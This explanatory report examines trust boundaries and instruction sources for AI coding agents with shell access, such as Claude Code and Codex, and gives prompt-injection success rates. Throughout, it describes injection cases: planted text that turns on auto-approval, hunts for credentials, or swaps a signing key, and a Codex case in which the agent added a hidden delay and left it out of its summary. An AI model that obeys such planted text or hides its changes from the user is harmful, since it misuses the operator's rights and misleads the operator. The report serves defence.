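# Trust boundaries for AI agents with shell access: what an operator must be able to see and control about instructions reaching the model

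## How agents run commands, and what a trust boundary is

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop with a program that carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results to it. Many agents, especially those that write software, have shell access, meaning they can run operating-system commands, normally with all the rights of the account that started them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer opens one in a project folder and types a request in plain English, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs programs until the model reports that the work is finished.

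The model takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the program around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model proposes, such as deleting a file or opening a network connection, and enforces whatever permissions apply. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent on its own machines and bears the consequences. The vendor is the company that supplies the harness, the model or both.

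The security problem starts with the text the model reads. Some of it comes from the operator, some from the vendor and much of it from strangers, and the model cannot reliably tell which is which.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "fix the failing tests" in a web application with a login module. The project folder contains a file named AGENTS.md, where the people who work on the project keep instructions for coding agents. This request is routine, but it raises most of the difficulties with agents.

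*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the Codex harness first assembles the context, meaning all the text the model receives for one step. The context is a list of messages, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex puts four items before the developer's request: a description of the sandbox (the limits on what shell commands can touch), any standing instructions from the developer's configuration file, further "user instructions" gathered from several places, and a note of the current folder. OpenAI's server then arranges everything into a single prompt and adds a system message whose content the server controls.

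The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it would probably name the shell tool and the command `pytest`, a common way to run Python tests. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which proposes the next step. Each new prompt contains the previous one in full, so the test output stays in the context until the harness summarizes a long conversation. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the closing message returns control to the developer.

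Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the same example request into six steps: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The developer typed four words and chose none of the commands. What the model read at each step shaped the next command it proposed. This makes agents useful, but it also means that a sentence in a file can become a command on somebody's machine.

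### Why a shell differs from a narrow tool

Bolin's sample configuration includes a tool that fetches the weather forecast for a given latitude and longitude. If something misleads the model into misusing it, about the worst result is a forecast for the wrong place. The shell tool in the same list accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit, and the command can be anything the operating system will run. The weather tool's designer decided in advance what it could do, but what the shell tool does depends on whoever can influence the wording of the command.

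*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's tools into reading, writing and executing, and treats executing as the broadest. An unrestricted command can read secrets, reach the network, install packages or rewrite the project's version history, all with the user's privileges. A single line can do several of these at once, such as reading a file of cloud passwords and sending its contents to a web address. Anthropic similarly describes Claude Code as able to run any command the developer could. Some harnesses are more restricted by default. Codex, for example, starts with no network access and can write only inside the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

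An agent that can write files may also be able to change its own settings. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes one such case in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. An attacker left text in a bug report or a code comment and waited for a developer to ask Copilot about it. The text recommended an update to a settings file. Copilot made the update, which turned on automatic approval, and every action after that ran without the developer's consent. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025. A list of obviously dangerous commands would not have caught the attack, because the first action was only a small edit to a configuration file.

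A misled chatbot produces bad text, which its user can read and reject, but a misled agent can run commands. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and gives an example from tests of 2025 versions of the coding assistants Copilot and Cursor. A planted instruction told the assistant to find cloud credentials on the machine. It began by scanning the entire disk, found that inefficient, and narrowed the search to the user's home directory. The attacker didn't need a script that fit the machine, as conventional malware does, because the agent worked out how to do the search.

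### Trust boundaries and confused deputies

Security engineers used the term "trust boundary" long before language models could run commands. A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parties that the designer trusts to different degrees, and where the system must therefore check them. Microsoft's *Threat modeling part 1* places one wherever data flows between two entities with different levels of trust. The usual examples, which appear in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, include the line between the public internet and a private network and the line between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. Requests that cross a boundary often need authentication (checking who is asking) and authorisation (checking whether they may have what they asked for). Data that crosses may need to be validated or blocked. For example,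 a shop's web server enforces a trust boundary when it checks that the "quantity" field in an order holds a number.

A trust boundary marks where a check belongs, whether or not one exists. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* traces the term to a 2003 programming manual and compares it with Microsoft's "security boundary", which in practice has come to mean a trust boundary that Microsoft has defended robustly for a long time. An agent has a trust boundary wherever a stranger's text comes in, but that boundary may be undefended. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure as an error, because later code can no longer distinguish them. An agent's context mixes them by design, putting the developer's request, AGENTS.md and the test output in the same list.

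The mixing matters more because ordinary operating systems don't require a command to show whose permission it is using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines "ambient authority" as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". File permissions on Unix work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the system grants or refuses the request based on which account is running the program. Bouras and colleagues apply a version of this idea to coding agents, in which naming a resource is enough to act on it. If the model writes the path of the developer's private login key into a command, the command succeeds because the developer's account is allowed to read that file, even though nothing in the request shows whether the developer wanted anyone to read it.

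The standard example of how this goes wrong is an incident from the late 1970s, described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The computing company Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory and let it write there so that it could record usage statistics. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

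Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse any file name in the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to use files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep extending the list. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one should apply to a given write. A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its rights on their behalf. As Miller and colleagues stress, the compiler used only access it was supposed to have. An ordinary permission check therefore passed, even though the access was used for the wrong purpose. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it, so that a user who wants output in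 a file must also supply the right to write there.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's picture of a servant with two masters to coding agents. One master is the operator who installed the agent, and the other is whatever outside text the agent last retrieved. The parallel holds, but the agent's position is worse than the compiler's in two respects. First, Tymshare's customer could supply only a file name, and the compiler's fixed code determined what happened to it, whereas text that reaches an agent can supply the file, the action and a plausible reason for the action. Second, the compiler drew some authority from each master, but a planted sentence brings none, so everything it achieves depends on the operator's authority.

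### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that a model reads, and the text causes the model to act against its operator's wishes. The name dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the name is misleading. His example of an attack involves a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security people call this form indirect because the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that it will later read.

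SQL injection is possible when a program pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, into a surname field, the database executes it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database has already settled the command's structure, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a surname, even if the text reads like a command to delete every record. The database engine enforces this separation for every possible input.

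A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. It receives everything in the context as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and predicts what comes next. Codex attaches roles to messages, and vendors train models to favour the higher roles, but roles only indicate how much weight the model should give some text, and other text can outweigh it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be prevented as thoroughly as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. His judgement is based on how current models work, and he has no proof that it must hold for all future ones. He also accepts that training, and marking outside text as data, make attacks harder. These measures lower the chance of failure, but the operator still can't list in advance the inputs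 that will get through.

The database comparison is incomplete because test output, unlike a surname in a database, has to influence what the agent does. If the output reports a missing package and suggests a command to install it, the developer would usually want the agent to follow the suggestion. A filter that stopped the model from acting on anything it found in a file or an error message would block the attack, but it would also keep the agent from doing its work.

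### Where the lines run

Bouras and colleagues open with an attack on someone in almost exactly the position of the developer with the failing tests. Someone who contributes to the project, or to a package it depends on, has tampered with a file that the tests load. When the tests run, their output includes an official-looking note that a signing key has changed and that the key in `src/auth/keys.py` must be replaced with a given value to restore the build. The attacker chose that value and, once it is in place, can forge the tokens that let users log in. The note contains no suspicious command, only a request to edit an ordinary source file, which is the kind of work the developer asked for.

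This scene has three parties. The operator is the developer, who wrote the request and whose account supplies all the authority. The vendor wrote the harness and the system message, and may add text during the session. Anthropic warns that if Claude follows a rule the user never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a saved change, the cause may be a reminder that Claude Code inserted. The outside author is anyone else whose words reach the model, in this case whoever tampered with the test file.

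Bouras and colleagues draw the boundary between operator and outside author according to where text comes from. They treat the request, the system prompt as the developer has configured it, and the developer's private settings as trusted. Everything from the project folder or from the output of a command is untrusted. That includes AGENTS.md, even though it exists to instruct agents, because any contributor can change it. If only the developer can edit that file, it would be reasonable to trust it. Test output is untrusted even though the developer's own agent ran the command, because other people wrote the tests and the packages that printed it.

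Running the tests crosses the trust boundary a second time. `pytest` loads and executes the project's code, so an outside author's code runs with the developer's permissions even if the model ignores every planted instruction. A developer who runs the tests by hand takes the same risk. Using an agent adds the risk that planted text, which can't execute by itself, can lead the model to issue a command.

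The boundary with the vendor differs from the others because the operator depends on the vendor's harness to enforce them. The operator therefore has to trust the vendor in the engineer's sense of relying on a component to work, even though the operator may never have read the vendor's instructions and might object to some of them.

The operator's words and the outside author's words sit in the same context, and ordinary code cannot enforce a boundary between them there. Once the model has read both, either could influence the next command it proposes. Bouras and colleagues therefore treat every tool call as an untrusted request, whatever the developer originally asked for. The harness can still check a command before running it, but it has only the command, not the reason the model proposed it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists as an open challenge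 making an agent's authority depend on the source of the instruction behind an action as well as on the agent's permissions.

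## Where an agent's instructions come from

An agent may run a command because of text the operator never typed or saw. To trace that text, the operator first needs to know every place it could have come from.

An instruction source is any channel that can bring text the model may follow into its context. This definition is based on the text's effect because a label doesn't reliably show whether the model will treat the text as an instruction. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents use outside programs called MCP servers. It sorts what a server returns into tool results, documents and prompt templates, but all three enter the same context. A response is therefore "data to the protocol but instructions to the LLM" (Yang, Fu et al., *SkillGate*, 2026).

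Text is data when the model uses it only as information, such as a list of prices to add up. An operator can't assume the model will use text only this way if it arrives through a channel that can carry a sentence. Such channels include the text a program prints, but not the number it returns to indicate success or failure. Executable configuration differs from both data and instructions because a program acts on it directly, whether or not the model has read it.

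### Testing the definition

Suppose a project's README, its introductory file, tells developers to "run the setup script". The author may never have used a coding agent. But if an agent reads the file, the model may run the script, so the README is an instruction source. A file can be an instruction source even if its author isn't hostile and the instruction is good advice.

An error message that suggests a fix is harder to classify, because one sentence can both report a fact and propose an action. The model may act on the suggestion, so error output counts as a source of instructions, and anyone who can influence what the failing program prints counts as an author of those instructions.

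A settings file that starts a program falls outside the definition. In Claude Code, for example, a settings file can attach shell commands, called hooks, to fixed events such as the end of every file edit. Anthropic says hooks run regardless of what the model decides, so training the model to ignore suspicious text won't stop a malicious one. An operator has to inspect hooks as code.

These categories overlap. A hook can return text to the model, which makes its output a source of instructions. An instruction can also become executable configuration when it leads the agent to edit a settings file, as in the Copilot attack described earlier. Anthropic (2026) reports that since June 2026, Claude Code's automatic-edit mode has asked for permission before writing files that can run code. A single file can also fall into both categories, as when an organisation's managed settings for Claude Code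 block commands and contain written instructions for the model.

Sometimes the harness determines the category. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its header can list the tools it may use. Li, Wu and colleagues found in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that Claude Code applies this list when it authorises actions, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents never reads it, so the list does not restrict agents built with that kit.

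### What one session contains

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session in which a developer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. The request is 45 tokens long. Before the developer types it, the context already holds about 7,850 tokens:

- 4,200 from the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions
- 1,800 from the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md
- 680 from notes the model saved in earlier sessions
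- 450 from descriptions of available skills
- 320 from the developer's personal instructions
- 400 describing the machine and naming the available MCP tools

None of this appears in the terminal. The agent then reads four source files (6,900 tokens), and a code search and a test run add another 1,800. Two more rule files load automatically because the agent has opened files that match them. When the agent reports success, the context holds roughly 19,700 tokens, about 0.2% of which come from the developer's request. The counts are illustrative, and a real session could be much larger.

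The terminal shows the model's explanations and edits in full, but it shows only a single line for each file the agent reads and a count of passes for the test run. The developer therefore sees very little of what the agent reads.

Message roles don't reliably identify authors. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, even though any contributor to the project may have written it. If the developer types `!git status` to run a command directly, the output enters the context as part of the developer's message. A model that prioritized everything in the user role could therefore prioritize text the developer didn't write.

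The instructions a vendor adds are hard for outsiders to list. *Transparency & Trust*, an analysis from April 2026, examined version 2.1.88 of Claude Code and counted 17 sections in its system prompt. Eight were fixed and covered topics such as tone, tool choice and care with destructive operations. The other nine varied with the session, for instance with the user's language or saved memory. The whole prompt was 4,000 to 6,000 tokens long.

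The same analysis counted about 50 kinds of reminder, short passages that the harness inserts into the conversation as it proceeds. They cover topics such as file changes, the remaining budget, the file open in the editor and hook results. The analysis estimated that reminders added 2,000 to 5,000 tokens to a typical 20-turn session that used the planning feature. Some reminders contain third-party text in the vendor's format. For example, instructions from MCP servers had moved from the system prompt into reminders.

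These figures describe one version. By late October 2026 Claude Code had reached at least version 2.1.305. According to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026), some models receive a shorter system prompt in place of the full one. Since 14 October, the session transcripts on the developer's machine have also included the system prompt sent with each request, so an operator can now read it there, although the terminal never displays it.

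### The sources compared

The table lists the main instruction sources, with details mostly from Claude Code. A source can change unnoticed if new text could reach the model without any notice to the operator.

| Source | Who can write it | When it loads | Does the operator normally see it? | Can it change unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's system prompt | The vendor | With every request | No, but transcripts record it | Yes, through an update or a remote change |
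| Reminders inserted during a session | The vendor, sometimes quoting files, servers or hooks | When an event triggers one | Mostly not | Yes |
| Operator settings and personal instructions | The operator, an employer's administrator, or a program with the operator's rights | At launch | Only by opening the files | Yes, if someone else edits them |
| User's message | The user, plus any output the harness attaches | At each turn | Yes | No, apart from attached text |
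| Project instruction files | Anyone who can change the project, including code that runs in it | At launch, or when the agent opens related files | The file name at most | Yes |
| Skills and plugins | The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Descriptions at launch, instructions on use | The name, not the instructions | Yes, even after approval |
| MCP tool descriptions | Whoever controls the server | Names at launch, descriptions usually on demand | No | Yes |
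| Command output and web pages | Anyone whose text the program prints or the page contains | When the agent runs the command or opens the page | A one-line notice or short summary | Yes, it can differ each time |
| Saved memory | The model, drawing on earlier sessions | At the start of a session | A brief notice | Yes |
| Summaries of earlier conversation | The model | When the context fills up, after a long idle period, or on request | A notice, with the text in a separate view | Yes |
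| Messages from other agents | Another model | When the other agent reports or sends one | A single row, which may expand | Yes |

The user's message is the only source the operator normally sees in full as it enters the context. Even settings under the operator's name can come from someone else. Anthropic notes that since 31 October 2026, settings that a company distributes through Anthropic's servers have applied on employees' machines without an approval prompt.

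### How Codex and Claude Code find project instruction files

Both agents look for standing instructions in files with agreed names. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out the search that Codex performs once, at the start of a run:

1. In the developer's own Codex folder, it takes `AGENTS.override.md` if that file exists and `AGENTS.md` otherwise.
2. It finds the top folder of the project and works down from there to the folder where the developer started it. By default, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains, the top folder is the one that contains `.git`, the version-control directory.
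3. In each folder along the way it takes at most one file, again preferring the override. If neither file exists, it tries any other names the developer has configured.
4. It joins the files in that order, and stops adding them when the total reaches 32 KiB, unless the developer has changed the limit.

Claude Code searches more places for instructions. Anthropic lists four levels, in loading order: an organisation-wide file installed by an administrator, the developer's personal file, the project's CLAUDE.md and a private file named CLAUDE.local.md. Claude Code also checks every folder above the one it starts in, even those outside the project. It loads instruction files from subfolders only when the agent reads something there. Rule files can name a pattern, such as all TypeScript files under `src/api`, and load when the agent reads a matching file.

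Any CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, to a depth of four. For example, the entry `@README` loads a project's README at launch. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project imports files from outside the project.

Until this year Claude Code read only CLAUDE.md, but by November 2026, according to Anthropic's *context window*, it could load AGENTS.md instead. Some projects had already linked the two files by hand. For example, the *CLAUDE.md* of QEMU, an open-source computer emulator, begins with a request that the agent read and follow AGENTS.md. The harness would insert an imported file at launch, but a file named in a written request enters the context only if the model opens it. A list of the files loaded at launch could therefore omit the one with most of the rules.

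The instructions an agent loads also depend on the folder it starts in. In OpenAI's sample project, the folder `services/payments` contains both an AGENTS.md and an override. When Codex starts in that folder, it loads the project's general instructions followed by the override, and ignores the AGENTS.md beside it. If it starts at the top of the project instead, it loads neither payments file. Claude Code, started at the top, would load any CLAUDE.md in the payments folder once the agent read a file there. An operator therefore has to know the harness, the starting folder and, for Claude Code, which files the agent will open to work out which instructions apply.

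Both vendors say that later text takes priority over earlier text, but most of this ranking depends on the model. Codex uses ordinary code to choose an override over the AGENTS.md beside it, so the rejected file never enters the context. When two loaded files conflict, however, the model receives both and has to choose between them. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick between contradictory rules arbitrarily.

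The order in which instructions load also favours outsiders. The organisation's instructions load first, then the developer's, then the project's. Anthropic states that loading personal rules before project rules gives the project's rules higher priority. This works well for formatting choices such as indentation but badly for a company's security policy, because a contributor to one project can add a line that contradicts the policy and loads after it. Anthropic therefore tells organisations to put anything they need to enforce into settings, which the harness applies whatever the model does.

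A software library can write a project's instruction file, just as a contributor can. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test that the company's security team reported to OpenAI in July 2025. The team built a library that wrote a new AGENTS.md whenever it detected that it was running inside Codex. When a developer asked Codex to change a program's greeting, the build ran the library, which wrote the file, and Codex followed the instructions in it. Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and a comment with instructions for AI summarisers not to mention the delay. The summary of the change left it out. The file wasn't under version control, so the project's history didn't record it.

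OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to what a malicious library could already do, and NVIDIA called this a fair assessment. The library was already running code and could have edited the program directly. Going through the agent also produced a summary that described only the change the developer had asked for. Under the loading rules OpenAI now publishes, a file written during a run would become part of the instructions at the next run, although the agent could still come across it earlier as an ordinary file.

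### Skills and MCP servers

Li and colleagues explain that a skill enters the context in three stages. At launch, the harness loads only the skill's name and a short description. When a request arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions and loads the full instructions of any skills that appear relevant. Those instructions can refer to further files, which the agent reads as needed. Because the skill's author writes the description, they strongly influence when the model chooses the skill.

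The agent runs a skill's scripts without loading their source code, and only their output enters the context, so the model can't detect a malicious line in a script. A single skill can combine all the categories discussed above: instructions in its main file, executable code in its scripts, and script output that may contain further instructions.

MCP servers also supply text before the agent uses them, because each tool comes with a description of what it does and when to use it. Maloyan and Namiot reproduce a demonstration in which the description of a tool named `fetch_data` began normally, then instructed the model to read the user's cloud credentials and include them in the tool's "metadata" field. The model would read this instruction while working out how to call the tool. A server can also change a tool's description after a user has approved the tool.

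A description can hold several pages of text. According to Claude Code's release notes for October 2026, the limit is 4,096 characters for a description loaded at the start, twice the previous limit, and 16,384 for one the model finds through the tool-search feature.

### How text outlives the file it came from

Deleting a bad file may not remove its influence on an agent. Agents summarize long conversations and carry notes from one session to the next, and both the summaries and the notes can keep what a text said without recording where it came from.

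When the context is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests, important technical points, relevant code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks, but not the full command output. Suppose the context includes the tampered test output described earlier, with its false note that a signing key needs replacing. The summary could record "replace the key in `src/auth/keys.py`" as an unfinished task. Even if the developer then found and deleted the tampered file, the task would remain in the summary, listed alongside work the developer did request.

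After writing the summary, the harness rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and reloads up to five files the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified. It doesn't immediately reload pattern-based rules or instruction files from subfolders, so at first the agent has only what the summary says about them. This can weaken security, because a legitimate restriction on the payments folder may drop out until the agent next opens a file there, while a planted task stays in the summary. Since October 2026, Claude Code has also summarized conversations of more than 200,000 tokens after about 54 idle minutes, so this can happen when nobody is at the keyboard.

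An agent's memory can carry instructions from one session to the next. By default, Claude Code saves notes that the model selects as useful for later, such as a build command or the cause of a recurring bug. The notes are plain text files that the developer can read and edit. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the main file, whichever is smaller. If a planted message leads the model to treat a particular download as necessary for a project's tests, the model could save that requirement as a note, and the harness could then load it in every later session on the same project.

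Codex has a similar feature that users must switch on. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that the feature turns earlier conversations into local files in the background, and advises teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md. Vaughan's *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026) reports that Codex places these memories among the developer instructions at startup. Command output from one session could therefore shape a note that outranks anything the user types in the next.

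OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an optional feature that generates memories from the user's screen, including text it recognises in screenshots. This widens the range of people who could write instructions that reach the model, because a web page or chat message could contribute to a memory just by being visible, even if nobody had asked the agent to read it.

A skill can achieve the same persistence more directly by editing AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Li and colleagues point out that the edit then affects sessions in which the skill never runs. Uninstalling the skill leaves the edit in place.

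Text also loses its source when one agent passes it to another. In Anthropic's example session, the main agent assigns some research to a subagent, a helper with its own context. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, so the main agent receives the conclusions but not the files behind them. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), separate Claude Code sessions on one machine have also been able to message each other since August 2026, sometimes without a request from the user. The receiving session displays a row the developer can expand, but the message contains only what the sending model wrote, without the conversation or files that led to it.

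## Why each unreviewed source adds risk

Every instruction source gives somebody a way to put text in front of the model. The case for treating this as dangerous has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model sometimes follows text regardless of who wrote it.
2. The agent can use the operator's rights.
3. Each source lets more people write to the context.
4. Nobody acting for the operator has checked what those people write.
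5. Therefore, each unreviewed source adds ways to misuse the operator's rights.

An unreviewed source may add very little risk, and it may be useful enough to justify that risk. The amount depends on how often models follow planted text, how much the agent can do and how many strangers can write to it, so an operator needs to know all three.

The third premise sometimes fails, because a new source does not always add people who can write to the model's context. If the same five people can edit both of a project's instruction files, the second file adds no one. Connecting the agent to a public bug tracker adds anyone who can file a bug, so it increases the risk much more.

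### Measuring an attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points through which an attacker can send something in or get something out. A simple count of these points would treat a locked side door and an open front gate as equals. The computer scientists Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing proposed a measure that weights each point by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of reaching it:

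attack surface = sum over all entry and exit points of (potential damage ÷ attacker effort)

One way to measure a program's attack surface is to estimate the damage an attacker could do through each function from the privileges it runs with, and the effort required from the access rights an attacker would need to call it. The measure has separate totals for functions, communication channels and stored data. It describes how exposed a program is, whether or not the program has known flaws, so even a well-written program can have a large attack surface.

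Suppose an agent reads a public error tracker, a project file that a few maintainers control, and the vendor's system prompt. Any of the three could lead the model to issue a shell command, so each scores 10 for damage. Anyone can write to the tracker (effort 1), changing the project file requires a maintainer's account (effort 5), and changing the system prompt requires a break-in at the vendor (effort 10). Dividing damage by effort gives 10, 2 and 1, for a total of 13. Disconnecting the tracker reduces the total to 3. Keeping all three sources but halving the damage the agent's account can do reduces it to 6.5.

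These scores are invented, but they show a difference between agents and ordinary programs. In an ordinary program, the potential damage varies widely between entry points because different functions have different privileges. An agent sends all its text to one model with one shell, so a web page it happens to open has much the same potential for damage as the operator's own instructions.

### How often models follow planted text

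Some of the most direct evidence for the first premise comes from *Your AI, My Shell*, a 2025 study of coding editors. Liu, Zhao and colleagues planted instructions in coding rule files, which developers download to tell an assistant how to write code in a particular language or framework. They took five of these files from a popular public collection, paired each with a matching open-source project, and wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE's catalogue of real attackers' methods.

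The instructions came from a library of commands that security teams use to test their monitoring tools. The researchers removed words such as "adversary" and "steal" and described each action in neutral English. A script opened the editor, loaded the poisoned file and asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rules. The script recorded every command the agent ran, with a limit of three minutes per test.

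Cursor, set to choose a model automatically, carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. When the researchers compared editors and models on one TypeScript project, success ranged from 41.1% for GitHub Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor in automatic mode. A program judged success by comparing the agent's commands with the intended ones. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found the program right 99.1% of the time, although about a tenth of the successful attacks hadn't completed the whole malicious action.

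The setup gave the attackers an important advantage because the editors ran commands without asking for approval. But it also limited them to one try at each attack, written in plain language, with no chance to revise what failed.

A smaller test used 20 of the attacks and varied the wording of both the developer's request and the attack. The wording of the request made little difference, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded with every version, including those that didn't mention the rule file. The wording of the attack mattered much more. When a heading presented the planted task as compulsory, 17 of the 20 attacks succeeded, but none did when the text only claimed that the task was for debugging. A success rate therefore depends on the attack's wording as well as the model, so an attacker who can try several wordings should do better than the average suggests.

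### Newer models and better attackers

One objection is that those models are old. The best current models do resist most attacks when tested on fixed sets of known ones, according to system cards, the reports that AI developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Competitors in a public contest had written attacks against leading models, and the benchmark uses 1,130 that worked well across different models. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0%. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

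In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results on a larger version of the test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15, lower rates than for any earlier Claude model tested. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%, roughly twice its July rates, because the test had changed. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved operating a screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding.

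Progress has continued since. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its system card in November. The September figures therefore describe a model one version behind the newest.

But these benchmarks replay attacks that people wrote for other models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had it attack newer models 200 times in each of the same scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

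Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer, on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5, which had resisted 99.6% of single attempts from the fixed set. Anthropic can also run probes, which inspect tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on them. With probes on, the success rate against Fable 5.1 fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

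Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk detection if they try 200 times. That argument is fair for private systems but weaker for public projects, because an attacker can install the same agent, download the same project and revise the planted text on their own machine until it works.

| Test | Model or product | What the agent was doing | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
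|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Cursor and Copilot | Coding with a poisoned rule file | 1 | No | 41.1–84.1% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and operating a screen | 1, then up to 15 | No | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Opus 5 | The same, with more scenarios | 1, then up to 15 | No | 0.4%, then 4.8% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | The same, with more scenarios | 1, then up to 15 | No | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
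| Anthropic, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Coding, against the first Shade attacker | 200 per scenario | Yes, on the same scenarios with earlier models | 9.26% of attempts, or 2.05% with probes |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Coding, against the stronger Shade attacker | 200 per scenario | Yes, on the same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% with probes |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Using a web browser | 10 per scenario | Only against an older model | 2.64% of attempts, or 0% with auto mode |

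Auto mode, in the last row, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. The result is encouraging, but the test reused attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

The results against Shade also show that an operator may not get the model they chose. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1 because it appears to involve hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger attacker's test, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 followed none of the planted instructions in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. Coding tasks that touch on security are especially likely to trigger the switch, so an operator should judge the risk by how well Opus 4.8 resists attacks.

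### One attempt and fifteen

Anthropic's July figures for Opus 5 are a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt and 2.0% for at least one success in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 3.0% (1 − 0.998^15). Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme case, suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to break and a single attempt at the last one succeeded 5.6% of the time. The average success rate across all 28 would be 0.2% for one attempt (5.6% ÷ 28). Fifteen attempts at the weak scenario would succeed at least once about 58% of the time, so the average within 15 attempts would be about 2.1%. Both averages are close to Anthropic's.

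Other results suggest the same kind of clustering. When Shade attacked Opus 5 in 14 screen-based scenarios in July, all its successes came in a single scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol also shows a much larger gap between the rate expected from independent attempts and the measured rate. If attempts were independent, the 3.1% success rate for a single attack would grow to about 38% within 15 tries, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

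Clustering lowers the benchmark's 15-attempt figure, but an operator whose agent does the same kind of work every day has little reason to be reassured. If that work resembles the weak scenario, the relevant rate is closer to 5.6% than to 0.2%.

### What the agent's rights allow

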